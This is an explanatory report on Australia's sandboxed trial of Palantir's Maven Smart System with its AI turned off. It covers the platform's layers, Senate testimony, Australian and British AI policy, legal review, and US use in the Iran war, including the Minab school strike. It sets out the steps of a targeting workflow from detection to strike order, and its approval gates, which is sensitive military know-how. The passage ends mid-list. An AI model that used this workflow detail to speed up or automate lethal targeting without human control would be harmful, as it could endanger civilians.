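# Testing military AI decision-support platforms in isolation before connecting them

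## What the platforms do and what Australia is testing

A military decision-support platform is software that gathers data from many sources, displays it and may recommend actions, while a person makes the decision. Armed forces use such platforms to track their own and enemy units, choose targets and assign weapons to them. The most prominent example is Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds and which US forces and some of their allies use for intelligence, targeting and command. In June 2026 an Australian general told a Senate committee that Australia's Department of Defence was testing Maven in a closed environment, with no connection to Defence's networks and with the software's AI turned off.

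That arrangement could be seen as sound caution, as harmful delay, or as a step that leaves the main problems unsolved. The merit of each view depends partly on what the platform can still do with the AI off, which is hard to guess from the outside. "Maven without AI" could mean anything from little more than a good map to most of a working targeting system.

### The layers of Maven Smart System

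In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a detailed public account of the platform. The account draws on Pentagon demonstrations, a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documentation. Because much of this material comes from people who built or bought the system, the account is a better guide to what the software does than to how well it performs.

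The name "Maven" refers to both a programme and a platform. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the programme includes work on automated target recognition, meaning models that find military objects in imagery. Maven Smart System is the platform on which officers see the results alongside much other data. The software that finds a vehicle in a drone video is therefore separate from the software that shows it on a commander's screen, even though users experience them as one product.

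Everything else the platform does depends on data integration. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports arrive in formats that weren't designed to work together, and before Maven an analyst might have walked between terminals collecting printouts. According to CSIS, the US command for the Middle East was feeding 179 data sources into the platform in 2024, and the number has grown since. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in an interview that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Those are round figures from the programme's founder, so they shouldn't carry much weight as a measurement. But they matter for the Australian trial because they suggest that much of what users value in the platform may come from joining up data, which doesn't need machine learning.

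The display and workflow sit on top of the data. Users share one live map and can act on an object from the same screens that show it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same sequence used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

When most people think of Maven as AI, they have its computer vision layer in mind. Models scan satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a potential target, and a human analyst then confirms or corrects the label. The argument for using these models is that there are too many images for people to review. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery.

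Once there is a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS does not explain how the algorithm ranks them. Sorting by distance would need only arithmetic, but a model that had learned its rankings from past decisions would be machine learning and much harder to check.

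The newest layer consists of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Palantir supplies them through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, and CSIS describes three tools in it:

- Maven Threads, with which users run analyses on documents that they upload.
- Maven Agent Studio, which provides interactive assistants with access to the organisation's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic, a kit for building functions on top of a language model without writing code.

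Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that handles imagery and maps, told Manson that language models could take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. He said they could also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and draft courses of action. An analyst can check a computer-vision detection, such as a box around a vehicle, by looking at the image, but has no image to check an interpretation of intent against.

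In practice, these layers can be separated. For several years, one Pentagon office managed the platform's text functions while the imagery agency produced the computer-vision models. *Air Force Tests Combat Use of Palantir's Maven AI System* (Smith, 2025) reports that a US Air Force training squadron paired the platform with a separate AI called Maverick to see whether the combination would make targeting faster and more accurate. The language model can also be replaced, though with effort. Anthropic's Claude has filled that role so far, but in 2026, after a dispute over terms of use, the Pentagon moved to have its vendors remove it. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said he couldn't simply turn on a few other models, because fitting one into classified systems takes a lot of work.

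So running Maven with its AI off is technically plausible, but it is less clear what "AI off" covers. The officials quoted in the press did not give senators a list of what they had switched off, so the right-hand column below is inferred from how each layer works.

| Layer | What it does in Maven | Does "AI off" cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data integration | Brings feeds in different formats together | Almost certainly not; the trial depends on it |
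| Display and workflow | Shows the shared map and moves a target from one step to the next | Probably not |
| Computer vision | Marks possible targets in imagery | Almost certainly, at least for models built into the platform |
| Recommendation algorithms | Propose and rank weapons for a strike | Unclear; it depends on whether the ranking is a fixed formula or a learned model |
| Language models | Answer questions, find patterns, draft courses of action | Almost certainly |

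Maven can take in the output of other companies' software. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which an external AI system produced the detections and Maven displayed them. A force could therefore switch off every model built into Maven and still see labels produced by an external model.

### The six baseline capabilities

Palantir's documentation divides the platform by task instead of by layer. CSIS quotes a list of six baseline capabilities from that documentation, which Palantir doesn't present as complete. The explanations of the first three are interpretations based on the wider CSIS account, not Palantir's definitions.

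- Battlespace management: the shared live picture of friendly forces, enemy forces and civilians.
- Target management: keeping track of possible targets as users review them and pass them on.
- AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution: help with working out an operation in advance and then running it.
- Computer-vision detections: the boxes and labels on imagery.
- Machine-assisted disclosure: a portal for deciding which intelligence a force may release to foreign partners, with a policy library that runs on a language model.
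- Generative AI: the language-model tools.

Four of the six involve AI by name or by description. The other two, battlespace management and target management, could plausibly run without it, and are the closest to what the Australian general described. The division isn't strict, though. When Palantir announced a wider roll-out of the platform to the US services in 2024, it listed "AI-enabled battlespace awareness" first, ahead of logistics, force management and targeting workflows. The company evidently thinks AI improves the map itself.

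### From a detection to a strike order

The Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, show how the layers work together in a single strike:

1. Data arrives from drones, satellites and other sensors, and a computer-vision model marks an object in it.
2. An analyst checks the label.
3. A user selects the object as a target, and the platform shows which strike assets are in the area.
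4. The user compares those assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, with a ranking from the recommendation algorithm.
5. The user chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Sensors watch the result, and the user reviews it on the platform.

A real targeting cell may well include more checks than a demonstration does, but the list gives a fair idea of what switching off the AI would change. In step 1, a person would have to find the object by eye or from another report, and step 4 might lose its ranking. The other steps, including the one in which somebody orders the strike, would work much as before. A trial without AI can therefore test much of the targeting process, as long as there is data to put through it.

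The sequence also shows where a force can put limits on the software. An approval gate is a point in a workflow that the system cannot pass until an authorised person approves. Step 5 is an approval gate if the software cannot send the order by itself. A deterministic control is a fixed rule outside the AI model that limits what the system may do and gives the same result for the same input. For example, a rule could block every strike request inside a listed protected area, regardless of the model's recommendation or confidence score.

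How much an approval gate leaves to the person depends on what the designers automate around it. In *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan relays conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. By that account, developers can automate parts of the platform so that a person approves a target and the system makes the remaining connections between the sensor and the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. This is a real approval gate, but it gives people a much smaller role than the six steps above, in which they check a label, select a target, compare weapons and give an order.

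### What Major General Vagg told the Senate

Australian Senate committees question officials about their departments' spending at estimates hearings. The Senate Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Legislation Committee's *Hearing Program Budget Estimates 2026–27* (2026) scheduled the Department of Defence to appear from the afternoon of 2 June 2026 and again on the morning of 3 June. Major General Richard Vagg, the head of land capability, answered the questions about Palantir. The Australian technology news outlet iTnews reported his answers in *Defence says Palantir is "sandboxed" in its environment*, which quotes him directly but selectively. Hansard, the official transcript, is the authority on the questions and his exact words.

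Vagg named the product as Maven and said Defence was using it in a closed environment: "it's not plugged into the Defence networks - it's called a sandbox." A sandbox in this sense is a closed computing environment where software runs without a connection to operational networks, which carry a military force's live data and orders. A fault in the trial software therefore shouldn't reach the systems the force depends on, and live data doesn't flow into the trial unless somebody brings it in by another route.

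iTnews prints the general's answer about AI as "We don't [have the AI function initiated]". Square brackets conventionally mark words that a reporter has supplied, so the phrase "AI function" probably comes from a senator's question. In its own paraphrase, iTnews reports that the AI functions built into the software aren't enabled, and that this sets Australia's use of Maven apart from that of other militaries. There is no good reason to doubt the substance of this, but people have been treating a two-word reply as a technical specification. It doesn't tell us, for instance, whether the general would count a weapon-ranking algorithm as AI.

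The contrast with other buyers looks real. Adamowski (2026) reported in November that Poland had signed a contract for Maven to support military decision-making with AI (*Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). In the United States, AI has been the purpose of the programme from the start.

Vagg said the main use of the Australian trial is to understand how to collate data so that commanders have "the right situational awareness and ability to select targets on the battlefield". He said Defence also wants to learn how such applications will inform future operations, and to "provide requirements for a permanent solution" that would connect to the Defence Targeting Enterprise.

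In procurement, "requirements" are the things a buyer will demand of a product. A trial that produces them is different from one that decides whether a product is safe to use, and it can succeed by showing officers what they don't need. The quoted testimony doesn't commit Defence to buying Maven as the permanent solution, or rule AI in or out of whatever Defence does buy. It therefore doesn't show that the trial is the first step of a plan to turn the AI on, or that Defence has decided to do without it.

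### The Defence Targeting Enterprise

The system that the trial is meant to inform is far larger than the trial. The Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026), the government's ten-year plan for military equipment, describes the Defence targeting enterprise as the people, processes and technology for detecting, identifying and tracking targets. Defence established it in 2024. (Britain's Ministry of Defence is setting up a Defence Targeting Enterprise Office of its own, as the minister Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*, told Parliament in January, and the two have similar names but are separate bodies.)

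The government plans to spend A$7.5–10 billion over the decade on the targeting enterprise and improvements to command, control and communications systems. The plan doesn't give the enterprise's share separately. It is also unclear which budget line would pay for a permanent successor to the Maven trial. A Department of Defence factsheet on the same programme lists the targeting enterprise under long-range strike, but puts "decision advantage and intelligence systems" under theatre command and control, which has a separate A$14–19 billion.

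The reason for the spending is the longer range of Australia's weapons. According to the plan, the Army's strike range has grown from 40 kilometres to 500 and should pass 1,000 with later missiles, while the Navy's has grown from 120 kilometres to about 2,500. An artillery unit that fires 40 kilometres can often find targets with its own observers and drones. At 1,000 kilometres, the information has to come from satellites, aircraft, ships or allies, and somebody has to put it together before the target moves. This would explain why the officer in charge of land capability answered the questions about Maven. The plan also promises "advanced decision support tools" for the Army's sensor and command networks, though it names no product in that paragraph.

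The plan says the Department of Defence expects the investments to help the force process targeting data rapidly and "prioritise targets with greater efficiency". This doesn't necessarily require AI, since staff can prioritise targets by hand or with a fixed scoring formula. But computer vision and recommendation algorithms are designed to process large amounts of such data rapidly, and it would be surprising if Defence had never considered them for the permanent system. This is an inference from the stated aim, and the press did not report any official saying it at the hearing.

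### What officials have left unsaid

The committee asked for answers to questions on notice, which officials answer later in writing, by 24 July 2026. No answer or later official statement about the Maven trial has surfaced since then. A later iTnews article, *Defence quiet on Australia's role in Five Eyes AI program Arcadia*, concerns a different programme. So far, the public description of the trial consists of a few sentences from one witness and lacks several details an outsider would need to judge it.

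- Which functions are off. "AI function" could refer to the language models alone, to those and computer vision, or to everything that ranks or recommends.
- What data the trial uses. Vagg spoke of aggregating "a whole range of data", which might be live intelligence that staff copy across, recordings from past exercises or invented data. Hawkins, in *Sovereignty surrendered*, an opinion piece hostile to Palantir, relays an assurance from Defence that its data stays on local infrastructure and that only vetted Australian staff have access. That assurance concerns Palantir's work for Defence in general, and it covers where the data sits, not what the data is.
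- Which units take part. Vagg referred to "the organisations that are currently trialling and using that system", so there is more than one. He was denying at the time that Palantir's staff are embedded in them, and the published quotations don't name any.
- What would count as success. Officials have given no criteria for accuracy, speed, security or usefulness, and no account of who will judge the results.
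- When the trial ends. The nearest thing to a date is the expiry in February 2027 of a A$10.4 million Palantir contract that iTnews mentions. A notice with matching dates, AusTender's *ICT System Platform* (2026), gives the Cyber Warfare Division as the contact, whereas Vagg's post is in land capability, so the contract may not be the one that pays for the trial.

Secrecy may explain some of these gaps, since a military has reasons not to publish which units are testing targeting software or what intelligence they load into it. It is a weaker reason for withholding an end date or not saying whether pass criteria exist.

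In the testimony that iTnews reported, neither Vagg nor any other official mentioned final human approval of strikes. Vagg came closest when he spoke of giving commanders the ability to select targets. This implies that commanders do the selecting, but it describes the software's purpose rather than a rule restricting it. The explicit assurance comes from the vendor, Palantir, which says that its system makes no lethal decisions on its own and that people designate and approve every target, according to Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the American use of Maven. Australian officials may well hold the same position, and may have stated it elsewhere, but a company's description of its product for the US military isn't evidence of the rules under which Australian officers would use it.

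## The case for testing first and enabling AI later

Vagg told senators what the Maven trial was for, but in the published quotations he gives no reason for turning the AI off. Anyone defending that choice has to draw on his stated aims, official policy and other writing on military AI. The argument doesn't require opposing AI. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, a commentary on the Australian Defence Force (ADF), says that "AI integration needs to happen" and that the open question is whether governance can keep pace. On this view, a force should learn to use the platform, sort out its data and finish its reviews before it adds the functions that are hardest to check, and while it can still easily abandon the platform.

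### Learning requirements before buying

Buyers of complex software often have to write their requirements before they have used anything like it. They copy the vendor's feature list or ask staff to imagine what they would want, then discover after signing that the product doesn't fit the way people work. Vagg instead aims to use the trial to find the requirements for a permanent solution. Officers in the trial can learn which data feeds they use and how old a report can be before it misleads them. Defence can then put those findings into a tender and let other companies compete with Palantir.

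The Australian Army Research Centre's *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage* argues that developers have made significant progress in demonstrating AI for land forces, and that attention must now shift to fitting it into command and control and governing its use. If integration is the obstacle, a trial of data and workflow tests it directly.

Running the platform without AI also helps a force find out whether it needs a given AI function. Under *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, teams should weigh AI against existing technology and record why they chose any AI component that carries major risk or above. An Australian team that had used Maven without AI for a year would have evidence for such a record. It might have found, for instance, that analysts lost most of their time waiting for imagery to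 arrive, which computer vision wouldn't fix.

One weakness is that officers who have used only Maven may write requirements that describe Maven, which would make a competition a formality. Defence can reduce the problem by stating requirements as results instead of naming features such as Palantir's target board, which only Palantir can supply. Any company can try to meet a requirement such as "show a new radar contact on every headquarters' map within ten seconds".

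### Telling data faults from AI faults

Suppose a headquarters turns on every function at once and the map shows an enemy truck in the wrong village. The computer-vision model may have mislabelled a tractor, the drone feed may have used a different coordinate system, or the platform may have displayed yesterday's position as today's. If the headquarters first tests the platform with the AI off, it can find and fix the last two faults with the model ruled out as a cause. If new errors appear when it later turns the model on, the model is the likely cause.

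These causes can combine in real operations. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), an American strike on a school during the Iran war allegedly relied on out-of-date data, an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, and human oversight failed to catch the error. If that account is right, a more accurate model might not have helped, because it would have used the same old data. Testers can discover that data is out of date in a trial without AI, although they can't learn how a model would handle it.

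The trial would also give Defence a baseline. JSP 936 allows a team to argue that an AI function is acceptable because it carries no more risk than the people or technology it replaces. To make that argument, the team has to know how well the people perform. Suppose analysts using the platform without AI find 80 of the 100 military vehicles in a recorded exercise and wrongly mark five civilian ones. If a model found 90 but wrongly marked 20, a commander could compare the two results and decide that the extra finds did not justify the extra errors. Without the analysts' results, the commander might be impressed by the 90 and not see that the model made more errors than the analysts.

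Staff training benefits in a similar way. JSP 936 calls for training that includes difficult cases in which a team has to fall back on other ways of working. Officers who learned Maven without AI would know how to carry on if a model failed or a vendor withdrew it. Before anyone turned the model on, they would still need separate training on when to trust it.

### Leaving while it is cheap

Defence can abandon an isolated trial without rebuilding anything on its own networks, because no live operation depends on it. It may also lose little money. If the A$10.4 million Palantir contract pays for the trial, which is uncertain, the contract is worth about 0.14 per cent of the lower cost estimate for the targeting enterprise and related command systems. Once commanders rely on a platform in operations, Defence has to retrain them and replace the platform without a gap in service if it wants to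 stop using it.

The argument for testing first has moral weight because some mistakes can't be reversed. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, their introduction to a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, describe growing calls for middle powers like Australia to speed up innovation and compress regulation. They ask who should bear the harm that comes from accepting more risk, and answer that in war the innocent too often do. A force that adopts a useful tool a year late loses a year of its benefits, but it can't undo a strike on the wrong building. The argument is weaker if a war starts during that year, so it works best for a country with some time to spare.

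### What Defence's AI policy requires

In March 2026, less than three months before the Senate hearing, the Australian Department of Defence released its general rules on AI, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025). The document carries a 2025 copyright date, but Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) covered it as a new release on 19 March. The policy applies to all AI technologies, whether for warfighting or office work, from research to decommissioning. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, follows a separate framework.

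The policy has three requirements:

- Lawfulness. Defence must comply with Australian law and with Australia's international obligations, including humanitarian and human rights law, at every stage of a technology's life.
- Adherence to values-based principles. An identifiable official must answer for outcomes, and staff must consider the effects on people. Defence must be able to trace how inputs relate to outputs. The technology must perform reliably in well-defined uses and have provisions for failure, and its design must allow staff to detect and correct unintended bias and harm.
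- Proportionate controls. The greater the likely and potential consequences, the stronger the controls, which include testing, training, reporting and reviews after incidents.

Individual accountability applies to all three. At each stage of a system's life, one Accountable Officer answers for it, such as the official who manages the capability or the one who controls its design. When the system moves from acquisition into service, the role passes to somebody else and Defence must document the transfer. Officers can delegate tasks but remain accountable, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

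Before a unit uses an AI function, an Accountable Officer must have documented and accepted its risks, limitations and controls. That officer must also choose a suitable form of human control and ensure that users are trained for it. If the function belongs to a weapon system, staff must have sought legal advice at the earliest opportunity. The policy does not set a pass mark for testing or a fixed order for these steps.

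The policy doesn't mention sandboxes or disabled AI either, so the design of the Maven trial goes beyond the published text. Defence may have regarded isolation as the proportionate control for targeting software, which would fit the policy. It may also have isolated the platform because software needs security accreditation before it joins a military network. No official has publicly linked the trial's design to the policy.

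Defence's approach to AI elsewhere suggests that "AI off" is a decision about this trial and not a general rule. iTnews' *Defence declares "absolute acceleration" in its AI adoption* reports that Chris Crozier, then about 12 weeks into his role as Defence's chief AI officer, told a parliamentary committee that the department's adoption of AI had sped up sharply in the previous three months. He also described frontier models as essential to the country's sovereignty. The article doesn't mention Maven, but a department that generally preferred to keep AI switched off would be unlikely to describe itself this way.

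The policy's definition of AI may also help explain what "AI off" covers. The policy adopts an international definition, which says that an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. That would include a learned weapon ranking but probably not a fixed formula, which involves no inference. If Vagg was using "AI" in the policy's sense, any learned ranking in the trial should be off, but his published answers don't show that he was.

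### Whether Article 36 covers decision-support software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. The duty applies while a state is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting the weapon, so it can begin well before a purchase. This favours testing first, because reviewers need evidence of how a system behaves and a trial can supply some of it.

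It is less clear whether the duty covers software like Maven. On a narrow reading of "means and methods", it does not, because the software itself injures nobody. Officers decide on each strike, and the law of targeting binds them whatever software they use, so on this reading a review of the software adds little. On a broad reading, the phrase includes whatever a force uses to decide whom to attack and to carry out the attack. That would cover a platform that marks targets, ranks weapons and sends the strike order, because it changes how the force fights even if a person approves each strike.

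The broad reading is more convincing for some functions than for others. A shared map of friendly units resembles older tools that nobody would call weapons. A learned ranking that feeds directly into a strike order is much closer to the use of force, and an error in it could make an attack unlawful. A sensible review would therefore look at what each function does in targeting instead of asking whether "Maven" is a weapon.

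Australian policy leaves this open. Its paragraph on Article 36 concerns AI in weapon systems and requires staff to ask lawyers whether a review is necessary and at which stages. If Defence decided that Maven was an information system and not part of a weapon system, that paragraph wouldn't apply, but the general duty to use AI lawfully still would.

Defence could review the software without settling whether to enable its AI. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, a policy paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that militaries should meet their Article 36 obligations for decision-support systems and also consider legality throughout design and use. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, cites recent multilateral discussions that treat legal reviews as central to responsible behaviour beyond the formal scope of Article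 36. It also argues that such reviews are essential but insufficient on their own.

One weakness in the case for testing first is that lawyers who review Maven with its AI off are reviewing a map and a messaging system. They may approve it quickly and correctly, but their approval would provide little information about the models. The sequence protects people only if there is another review before Defence enables the AI.

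### Reviewing a model again after it changes

Unlike a rifle, an AI model may change considerably after it passes legal review. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, a post from the Lieber Institute, the US Military Academy's centre for the law of war, makes the general point that states may have to adapt their usual approach to suit the characteristics of AI. One of its proposals in progress is a guide to good practice, which the Australian legal scholar Damian Copeland helped to develop. Copeland has also written an article for the Australian Army Journal on the role of Article 36 reviews across the life of a military AI system. Five years earlier, *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) had described Australia as committed to reviewing all new means and methods of warfare, but how often a changed model counts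 as new is disputed.

The argument for a fresh review is that lawyers approve a system on evidence about a particular version. If a vendor retrains the model, the new version may handle a vehicle that is hard to identify differently, and the old test results no longer apply. Replacing the model is a bigger change. The Pentagon's move to have Claude removed from its vendors' systems shows that a force can have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to performance.

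However, if every update needed a full legal review, lawyers might never finish. Defence Connect's *From hardware to algorithms*, which introduces a podcast on AI in Australian defence, describes frontier laboratories as releasing new capabilities weekly. Even a well-staffed legal office couldn't keep up, and people would probably call every update minor to avoid the review.

A workable rule would depend on the size of the change. A new model, a new task or a new degree of automation would require another legal review. For smaller updates, engineers would repeat a fixed set of tests and consult the lawyers if the results shifted. Defence could also refuse automatic updates, so that it kept using the version it had reviewed. The Australian policy allows for more than one review in a system's life but doesn't specify which changes would trigger another.

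### How Britain approves military AI

JSP stands for Joint Service Publication, and JSP 936 is far more detailed than the Australian policy. It explicitly covers AI in decision-support tools, including those that develop courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics. The level of approval depends on the risk of each use. Suppose a British team wanted to turn on a learned weapon-ranking function in Maven. Under the directive it would have to:

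1. Assess the ethical risks at the outset, including the effects on the people whom the force might target, and repeat the assessment if the project's scope or outputs change materially.
2. Rate the overall risk by impact and likelihood. The rating determines who must approve the function, and a risky programme may have to go to the ministry's investment committee or even to ministers when its cost alone wouldn't take it there.
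3. Give the function special attention if it contributes to "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and refer it to the ministry's central AI policy unit if the risk is high enough.
4. Satisfy the Responsible AI Senior Officer, whom each major branch of the ministry must appoint, that the foreign-built AI meets British policy.
5. Demonstrate that the function works across its intended operating conditions, including realistic edge cases, and behaves safely when it meets something outside them.
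6. Monitor its performance in use and, after any update, test both its existing and its new behaviour.

The directive requires ministry teams to make AI suppliers demonstrate that they can deliver a product that deserves its users' confidence. It also recommends that contracts address access to data and algorithms throughout the product's life. A force that discovers its need for access during a small trial can still bargain for it, whereas one that already depends on the product has less leverage.

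If a team demonstrates performance in a sandbox, or anywhere else other than the final operational system, the British directive requires it to analyse and mitigate the differences between the two. A good result in isolation therefore counts as evidence, but the team has to show why it should hold after connection. The directive doesn't require a period with the AI off, and it leaves teams free to choose their development process. Australia's trial is designed more cautiously than British rules demand, although Britain has written down much more about what must happen before the AI is switched on.

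A weakness of the British system is that teams base approval levels on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. A team that relies on a human operator to catch bad recommendations can therefore give its system a lower risk rating, and a less senior person may then approve it. If the operator catches fewer errors than the team assumed, both the rating and the approval level were wrong. The directive requires units to take a system out of use when it behaves outside acceptable bounds, but by then it may already have influenced decisions.

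### The complaint that Australia's policy is thin

In *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, an article for The Conversation, Assaad and Goussac (2026) welcomed the policy's commitment to legal review of AI in weapon systems, which they consider meaningful and rare. But they complained that the policy reads more like a statement of intent. It relies on testing as a key control without explaining how Defence will test systems that can behave unpredictably in military conditions. They also found little on how the Army, Navy and Air Force will carry out the requirements, or on resources, monitoring and reporting.

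They are right about the text, and the comparison with JSP 936 supports them. Defence could answer that test procedures don't belong in a short public policy. The policy commits Defence to adjusting existing governance or setting up new mechanisms as needed, and it makes the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre responsible for developing ways to check compliance. Detailed instructions may exist inside the department. Britain's directive is more detailed, but two years after its publication War on the Rocks was still calling for the British government to invest in mandatory testing and in openness about implementation.

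Any unpublished instructions do not seem to have reached the people who need them. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls the March policy the right one but repeats the criticism about its implementation. It describes a hypothetical operational commander who has ninety seconds to make a decision, when nobody has set the standard, written the doctrine or explained the procedure. The commander makes the right decision by luck, and the next commander might not.

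The criticism about missing detail supports the Maven trial's caution, because a force that hasn't settled how to test AI for targeting has a good reason to leave it off. But without published conditions for turning the AI on, outsiders can't tell a staged plan from an indefinite postponement, and officers under pressure could enable it with no agreed standard to meet. Opinio Juris suggests that states can protect the results of their legal reviews while disclosing how they conduct them, at what points in a system's life and against which standards. Defence could publish the same information about its tests of Maven's AI functions before it enables any of them.

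## The case that testing first is costly delay

Testing a tool in a sandbox for a year may delay its improvement as well as its use, because software like Maven improves when soldiers use it and complain about it. Meanwhile, allies and rivals continue using theirs. If war comes, officers who have never worked with AI recommendations will have to learn during the fighting, when mistakes do the most harm. On this view, Australia should use the platform in exercises and then operations with its AI on, and fix problems as they appear.

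### How soldiers improved Maven by using it

Much of the evidence comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, developed Maven with its suppliers. Probasco (2024) studied the series for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *Building the Tech Coalition*. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

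The corps worked in 90-day cycles. Developers changed the software, soldiers used it in an exercise, and the soldiers' feedback shaped the next changes. Company engineers worked alongside the soldiers, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. The programme sometimes gave two vendors the same task and compared the results. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the artillery, could set goals for each cycle instead of the fixed requirements that military buyers usually write.

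Soldiers told the researchers, for example, that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. They reported this to the developers, who made it work better across different conditions. One soldier at first said bluntly that AI for artillery didn't work. With experience, operators came to rely on the algorithms but turned them off when they saw accuracy drop. It's hard to see how officers could learn when to do that from a platform with its AI already off.

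If the most useful features emerge from repeated changes, a requirements document could be out of date before anyone signs a contract. This is a good argument against using the Australian trial mainly to write requirements for a permanent system. Officials haven't said whether Palantir changes the software in response to feedback from Australian users.

The Scarlet Dragon exercises are a weak argument against isolation, because they started with basic simulations and worked up to live rounds fired at practice targets. One contractor tested the software continuously, and new companies worked in closed-off areas of a separate secure network. The corps therefore had something like a sandbox, but with the AI on. Australia could do the same without connecting Maven to an operational network.

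### Twenty people against two thousand

In Scarlet Dragon's best-known result, about 20 people in the corps used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, according to Probasco. That cell, which handled targets that might soon move or disappear, had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

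If 20 people with Maven can do roughly the targeting work of 2,000 without it, the saving matters more to Australia than to the United States, because a small force can't assign 2,000 people to targeting. Even if the true saving were only a tenth as large, so that 20 people could do the work of 200, most commanders would still want the software.

But the comparison has serious gaps. The study doesn't define "performance" or explain how it was measured, and it keeps its interviewees anonymous. The Iraq cell worked in a real war, where the enemy hid and mistakes could kill people, whereas the corps was firing at practice targets. The two staff counts also may not cover the same jobs. If the 2,000 included people who maintained networks and prepared intelligence, a fair count for the corps would include the people who did that work for its 20.

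The figure also doesn't isolate the contribution of AI. The later cell had the benefit of twenty years of improvements in satellites, networks and digital maps. Maven also replaced a manual process for requesting permission and matching munitions to targets, and much of that gain could come from the workflow software. An Australian headquarters that connected Maven with the AI turned off might get part of the saving, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. Keeping the platform unconnected therefore causes a different loss from keeping its AI off, and we can't tell from the staffing figure which loss is larger.

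Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting decisions to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### A thousand targets in a day

The second prominent figure comes from the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't say which earlier operation it is comparing with. An anonymous official at the US imagery agency told Katrina Manson, for her book on Maven, that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold increase, but the public account of that claim includes no method either.

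UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, relaying a Defense News report, adds that Pentagon officials say the forces used Maven to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The two totals imply that the pace fell from about 1,000 targets on the first day to about 330 a day over the next three, though both are round minimums, so these rates are rough. The drop suggests that many of the first day's targets came from lists that staff had prepared before the war, but limits on aircraft and missiles could also explain it. Either way, the first day's total isn't a reliable measure of how fast Maven finds new targets.

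The staffing figure and the strike totals both measure throughput, meaning how much targeting work a force completes and with how many people. Throughput has military value. A missile launcher that moves after 20 minutes will escape a headquarters that needs an hour to approve a strike, however careful the review. Faster processing matters less for a fixed target such as a building, unless the plan depends on hitting everything at once.

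Throughput doesn't measure whether the targets matched their records, how many civilians the strikes killed, or whether destroying the targets advanced the war's aims. A force could double both its strike rate and its error rate, and the higher throughput would still look like progress. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. By most accounts the models have improved since then, but officials have published strike totals from Iran without matching accuracy figures.

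### What investigators found about the Minab school strike

The first day's targets included an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but hasn't released the report. The most detailed account of the investigation's findings is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting and on unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry.

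According to those officials, the strike followed from several failures:

- The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Builders had walled it off by about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows play markings on the ground. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database.
- The old military classification went into Maven along with other potential targets, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day.
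- Some staff at US Central Command, which conducted the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials didn't know why they expected this.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which cut the time for finalising targets. Staff had once taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and much of that work now took minutes.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, though it isn't clear that a review would have caught the error.

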